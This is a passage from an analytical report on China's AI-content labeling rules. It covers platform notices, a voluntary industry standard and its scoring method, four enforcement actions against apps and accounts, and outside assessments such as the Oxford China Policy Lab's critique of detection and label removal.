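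On Douyin, ByteDance's short-video app, the notice reads "This work contains AI-generated content" in semi-transparent text in the lower left corner of the video. Xiong calls it small and unobtrusive. Kuaishou puts further notices in the title bar under the video.

In 2026, platforms began pressing users harder to declare AI content. Xiaohongshu announced on 13 February that it would restrict the distribution of AI posts that users had not labeled. *Xiaohongshu to Limit Reach of Unlabeled AI Posts After Seedance 2.0 Backlash* (Dou, 2026) reports that users had complained about realistic videos from ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 model that impersonated public figures. From 14 June, short-video platforms required users to select an AI label when publishing AI-generated content, according to an opinion piece on the financial site CNFOL (2026). This makes the declaration harder to forget, but users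 can still answer falsely.

Compliance among AI services has been less uniform. CAC said in September 2026 that the chatbots Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie Bot were following the labeling rules more closely, and that the app stores of Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and Vivo were rechecking apps they already listed. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reported both claims without figures. ByteDance's overseas version of Seedance 2.0 produces video without a visible mark by default. The Oxford China Policy Lab (OCPL) notes that the Chinese rules do not cover this version but that people in China can use it through a VPN. Its videos can therefore reach Chinese platforms without a visible label.

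### An industry standard for managing labels

GB 45438-2025 describes the finished label but not how a company should organize its labeling work. A voluntary standard, T/CFEII 0024-2025, is meant to fill that gap. China's electronics and information industry federation issued it on 25 August 2025, a week before the labeling rules took effect, and it applied from the same day.

The federation's text lists 19 drafting organizations, including Huawei Cloud, the speech-technology company iFlytek, Kuaishou, the ride-hailing company Didi, the appliance maker Midea, Zhejiang University and a research institute of the industry ministry. ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu are not on the list, so most of the companies with the largest AI services and platforms had no formal part in the drafting.

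The standard divides label management into five areas: organization, technology, quality, compliance and security, and the label life cycle. These contain 20 items, each with several clauses. Some clauses give ordinary management advice, such as writing job descriptions for labeling staff. Others address weaknesses in the system. For example, when a file changes format or moves between platforms, a company should preferably be able to carry the whole label across. If it can't, it must be able to respond in some way, such as by repairing the label, recording the failure or telling those affected.

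An appendix contains a suggested method for scoring companies. An assessor gives 1 point for each clause a company meets, 0.5 for each it partly meets and 0 for each it fails. Clauses that don't apply are left out, and the average is the item's score. The items in an area normally have equal weight, as do the five areas, and the total runs from 0 to 100.

Under this method, a company that failed every clause on adding labels but met all the others would still score 95 out of 100. Adding labels is one of four items in the technology area, which makes up a fifth of the total, so the company would lose only 5 points. The appendix is also only an example and sets no pass mark. A high score is therefore poor evidence that a company complies with the mandatory standard.

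The clauses on quality may prove more useful. They recommend that companies regularly check their explicit and implicit labels, for instance by sampling, and keep a list of the problems. A company that does this will have data on its own compliance, but the standard doesn't call for any of it to be published.

### Enforcement cases

Four published actions show how regulators have applied the rules.

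| Published | Who | Duty broken | Reported penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 November 2025 | A group of mobile apps | Explicit labels, including in exported files; metadata labels; platforms' checks, notices and declaration tools | Summonses, deadlines for correction, removal from app stores, shutdowns |
| 12 February 2026 | 13,421 user accounts, and online sellers of label-removal tools | Users' duty to declare and label AI content; ban on supplying removal tools | Action against the accounts; removal of over 543,000 items and of the tools on sale |
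| 28 April 2026 | ByteDance's Jianying, Maoxiang and Jimeng AI | "Effective" labeling, with no specific failure reported | Summonses, correction orders, warnings, penalties for responsible staff |
| 15 September 2026 | A Sichuan company's WeChat mini-program | Explicit labels, including in exported files; metadata labels; a separate duty to complete a security assessment | Order to take the service offline |

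In November 2025, 12 weeks after the rules took effect, CAC acted against mobile apps that had violated them. The violations listed in Bird & Bird's *China TMT* cover most of the duties of generation providers and distribution platforms. One was putting implicit labels in the wrong place, which suggests that inspectors examined the files as well as what appeared on screen. MLex's *China moves against mobile apps over lapses in AI-content labeling rules* (2025) confirms the summonses and removals, and Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China imposed warnings, rectification orders and app-store removals* also reports warnings. Bird & Bird's summary doesn't name the apps or match penalties to violations, so it is unclear which violations led to removal from app stores.

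**February 2026.** Yonnex Li (2026), in *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin*, called this the first major enforcement action disclosed under the rules. The November action came earlier, but this one had totals, which TechNode (2026) also reported. The law firm Merits & Tree (2026) lists five groups of typical cases:

- Invented stories, such as a dog that rescued a baby at a high-speed rail station.
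- Face-swapped or voice-cloned celebrities, including unauthorized greeting videos for sale.
- Fake pictures and videos of fires.
- Violent or vulgar versions of children's cartoon characters.
- Tutorials and software for removing AI labels, including a tool for pictures from ByteDance's Doubao.

In the first four groups, the missing label came with another offense, such as deception or harm to children, so these cases don't show whether CAC would pursue someone who merely forgot to label a harmless AI picture. The fifth group is a purer labeling case, since supplying such tools itself breaches Article 10. The penalty for accounts is also unclear. Yonnex Li wrote that CAC ordered platforms to remove them, but Merits & Tree's summary says they were "dealt with according to law and agreements", which could also cover milder measures.

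In April 2026, CAC found that three ByteDance apps had broken the Cybersecurity Law, the interim measures on generative AI and the Labeling Measures. The apps were the video editor Jianying; Maoxiang, which lets users create and talk to virtual characters; and the image and video generator Dreamina, called Jimeng AI in Chinese. Neither *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* (Jiang, 2026) nor TechNode reports which labels were missing, which limits what other companies can learn from the case. Xiong had reported that Jimeng AI used an optional watermark designed to survive editing and screen recording, but if so, this extra protection did not excuse failures elsewhere.

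Jiang mentions "strict penalties" for responsible staff, while TechNode writes of "stricter accountability", which could mean internal discipline. Reuters notes that the CAC gave no details. None of the three reports mentions removal from app stores, the penalty some of the unnamed apps had received in November.

**September 2026.** The Sichuan mini-program offered AI chat and image generation. *Key Takeaways from the CAC's Latest Enforcement Cases* (HexCode, 2026) concluded that poor labeling may lead directly to a product's removal. But the company had also skipped a required security assessment, so labeling may not have been the deciding factor.

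In another case from the same batch, a company in Jiangsu had also skipped the assessment for its generative AI service, but HexCode mentions no labeling failure. The regulator ordered corrections, issued a warning and held staff accountable, with no reported shutdown. The missing labels may explain the different outcome in Sichuan, but two cases that may differ in other ways aren't enough to establish this.

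Across the four actions, regulators relied on correction orders and removals, and no report gives the amount of a fine. Xiong puts the maximum at 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) without citing a provision. Removal from an app store or WeChat could cost a small developer more than that. The public warning probably hurt ByteDance more than the rest of its penalty.

Individual sellers are harder to deter. Wang Jun, the lawyer interviewed by *Legal Daily* about fake news broadcasts, said that these sellers close their accounts and shops as soon as complaints arrive. Their advertisements go mainly to older users' feeds and private groups, where regulators struggle to collect evidence. Fines for false advertising depend on what the seller spent on the advertisement, which is often impossible to establish, so they tend to be low. In one Beijing case, a company paid a 5,000 yuan fine for false health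 claims that its AI presenter made about ordinary food, not for a missing label.

### What the totals leave out

In early September 2026, CAC announced much larger totals: more than 5.61 million items removed, and action taken against more than 49,000 accounts and more than 2,400 websites and apps. These figures come from a campaign against all kinds of AI misuse, including false information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation and harm to minors. Xinhua's report doesn't separate labeling violations from the rest, so the totals don't measure how well companies or users comply with the standard.

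The February totals are more relevant but lack a denominator. China Daily (2026) reported that people produced more than 2 billion AI-generated audio and video clips in China in 2025, or about 5.5 million a day. The 543,000 items removed in February equal about a tenth of one day's production. This comparison is rough because many clips never reach a public platform and the removals may include text and pictures. Still, it shows that a large removal figure is weak evidence about the content that remains.

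Neither CAC's reported totals nor the assessments by OCPL and Xiong include a compliance rate, which would require a sample of posts known to be AI-generated and a count of those with the required labels. TC260's survey, cited by CAC bureau head Yu Yonghe, asked users whether they had noticed labels, so it does not measure compliance either.

The nearest thing to a platform test is a handful of informal checks:

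- In February 2026, after CAC had pressed platforms to act, a researcher from the newsletter ChinaTalk found many unlabeled AI videos on Xiaohongshu, as OCPL reports.
- In early June, OCPL's own author, Zilan Qian, still found many clearly AI-generated videos without labels on Xiaohongshu and WeChat's video channels.
- For its September article, *Legal Daily* looked at accounts that imitated news outlets. Some of their AI videos had labels, while a few had only the platform's notice that they might be AI-generated.

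None of the three checks includes a sample size or the share of videos that were unlabeled, so they show that unlabeled videos were easy to find but not how common they were. The first two also relied on people recognizing AI video by eye, so they would have missed the most convincing fakes, for which labels matter most.

### The Oxford China Policy Lab's assessment

OCPL published the most detailed outside assessment nearly ten months after the rules took effect. It credits China with a mandatory system that has measurable requirements and makes someone responsible at every stage, from the model developer to the user. It finds that AI services label their output, though commercial interests affect how. Its main criticisms concern what happens to the content after it leaves the service that made it.

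**Unlabeled content gets through.** OCPL considers detection an unreliable fallback for files without a metadata label. It cites research in which commercial detectors scored 91% on fully AI-generated images but only 55% when AI had changed part of a real image. Other detectors lost up to 40 percentage points of accuracy on images from unfamiliar models. These results come from general detection research, so Xiaohongshu's or Douyin's own systems may do better or worse.

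The volume of posts, over 9 million a day on Xiaohongshu, adds to the difficulty. From January to April 2026, the platform dealt with over a million cases of AI misconduct, mostly accounts run by AI. Nearly 150,000 of the cases were fake AI-generated posts, or about 1 in every 7,000 of all posts at that daily rate. The ratio could mean that such posts are rare or that Xiaohongshu misses most of them.

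OCPL also compares the 960,000 items that a CAC campaign removed in two months with the more than 130 million videos uploaded each day across the Chinese internet. The point about scale is fair, but the removal figure matches the April to June 2025 campaign that Xiong describes. That campaign ended before the labeling rules took effect, so it is not evidence of how CAC has enforced them.

Labels are easy to remove. Free tools on GitHub and paid services on Taobao strip visible marks from images and video. Users have also found that some AI companies' own watermark-removal features erase the companies' AI labels, and that downloading a picture a different way can leave it unmarked. OCPL described the label-removal trade as thriving in mid-2026, several months after CAC acted against sellers in February.

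Writers on Xiaohongshu and Weibo complain that platforms mistake their posts for AI text when the posts follow a popular template. Digital artists have begun livestreaming their drawing to prove that the work is their own. In November 2026, CCTV News reported a case at the Beijing Internet Court in which a user sued a platform for treating original work as unlabeled AI content. After such a finding, a platform may reduce a post's reach, take it down or restrict the account. The Labeling Measures set no procedure for contesting such a finding.

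OCPL argues that the two kinds of error reinforce each other. Creators who fear a false accusation look for ways to avoid detection, and the tools they use make AI-generated content harder to catch. This is plausible, but OCPL supports it with complaints and examples and gives no figures for how many creators do this.

OCPL attributes the uneven results to each platform enforcing the rules as far as suits its business interests. Xiaohongshu depends on a sense of personal connection, so automated accounts threaten its business. A platform that earns money from traffic may be more tolerant of them. OCPL also thinks that regulators accept some non-compliance and use repeated campaigns to limit it. It infers this from the pattern of enforcement, not from a stated CAC policy.

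According to OCPL, the most basic gap is the lack of a binding measure of how well platforms must detect AI content. Before setting one, CAC would have to decide which content platforms must check, since they need not scan every upload. A strict accuracy target could also lead platforms to flag more human work as AI-generated, unless it limited these false positives as well as missed AI content.

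### Favorable readings

Chinese experts close to the government have judged the rules more favorably, but mostly on their design. Zou, of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, praised the division of duties among AI services, app stores, platforms and users, and argued that measurable requirements had turned broad principles into rules companies could follow. Li expected the system to help restore trust in online content. Both wrote in September 2025, before any of the enforcement cases, so their articles are better read as explanations of the policy than as evidence of its results.

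Li was also more cautious than Yu about how practicable the rules were. Li wrote that labeling should expand in stages, with different guidance for different kinds of companies, because AI technologies, industries and uses differ so much. Li also called for coordination between platforms and wider access to safety technology, which suggests that some smaller companies were not ready when the rules took effect. This is slightly at odds with Yu's claim that pilot tests had made the rules considerably more practicable, although rules can be workable for large platforms and still hard for small ones.

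*China's AI content-labelling rules tame risks* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, supports the rules with the story of Wang Hao, a guesthouse owner in Lanzhou who posted an AI video of a "new Maybach" in August 2025. Old friends called to ask for loans. Wang said that people would not have believed the video a month later, when the rules required a label. His claim assumes that he would have declared the video as AI-generated or that the platform would have detected it.

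Xiong, writing independently, makes the strongest case that the rules are workable. The labels are now common on Douyin, and China's AI industry kept growing while companies introduced them, which is good evidence that labeling did not seriously harm the industry. Xiong's evidence of enforcement is weaker because the 2025 campaign statistics predate the rules, and a January 2026 campaign by the broadcasting regulator mainly targeted AI-altered television dramas and historical figures, not missing labels.

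Xiong accepts that criminals won't label their fakes, but argues that labels on legitimate content give people a reason to look harder at anything without one. However, viewers who come to expect labels on AI content may mistake a realistic but unlabeled fake video for a real recording. Which effect is stronger depends on how much unlabeled AI content viewers see and how they interpret a missing label.
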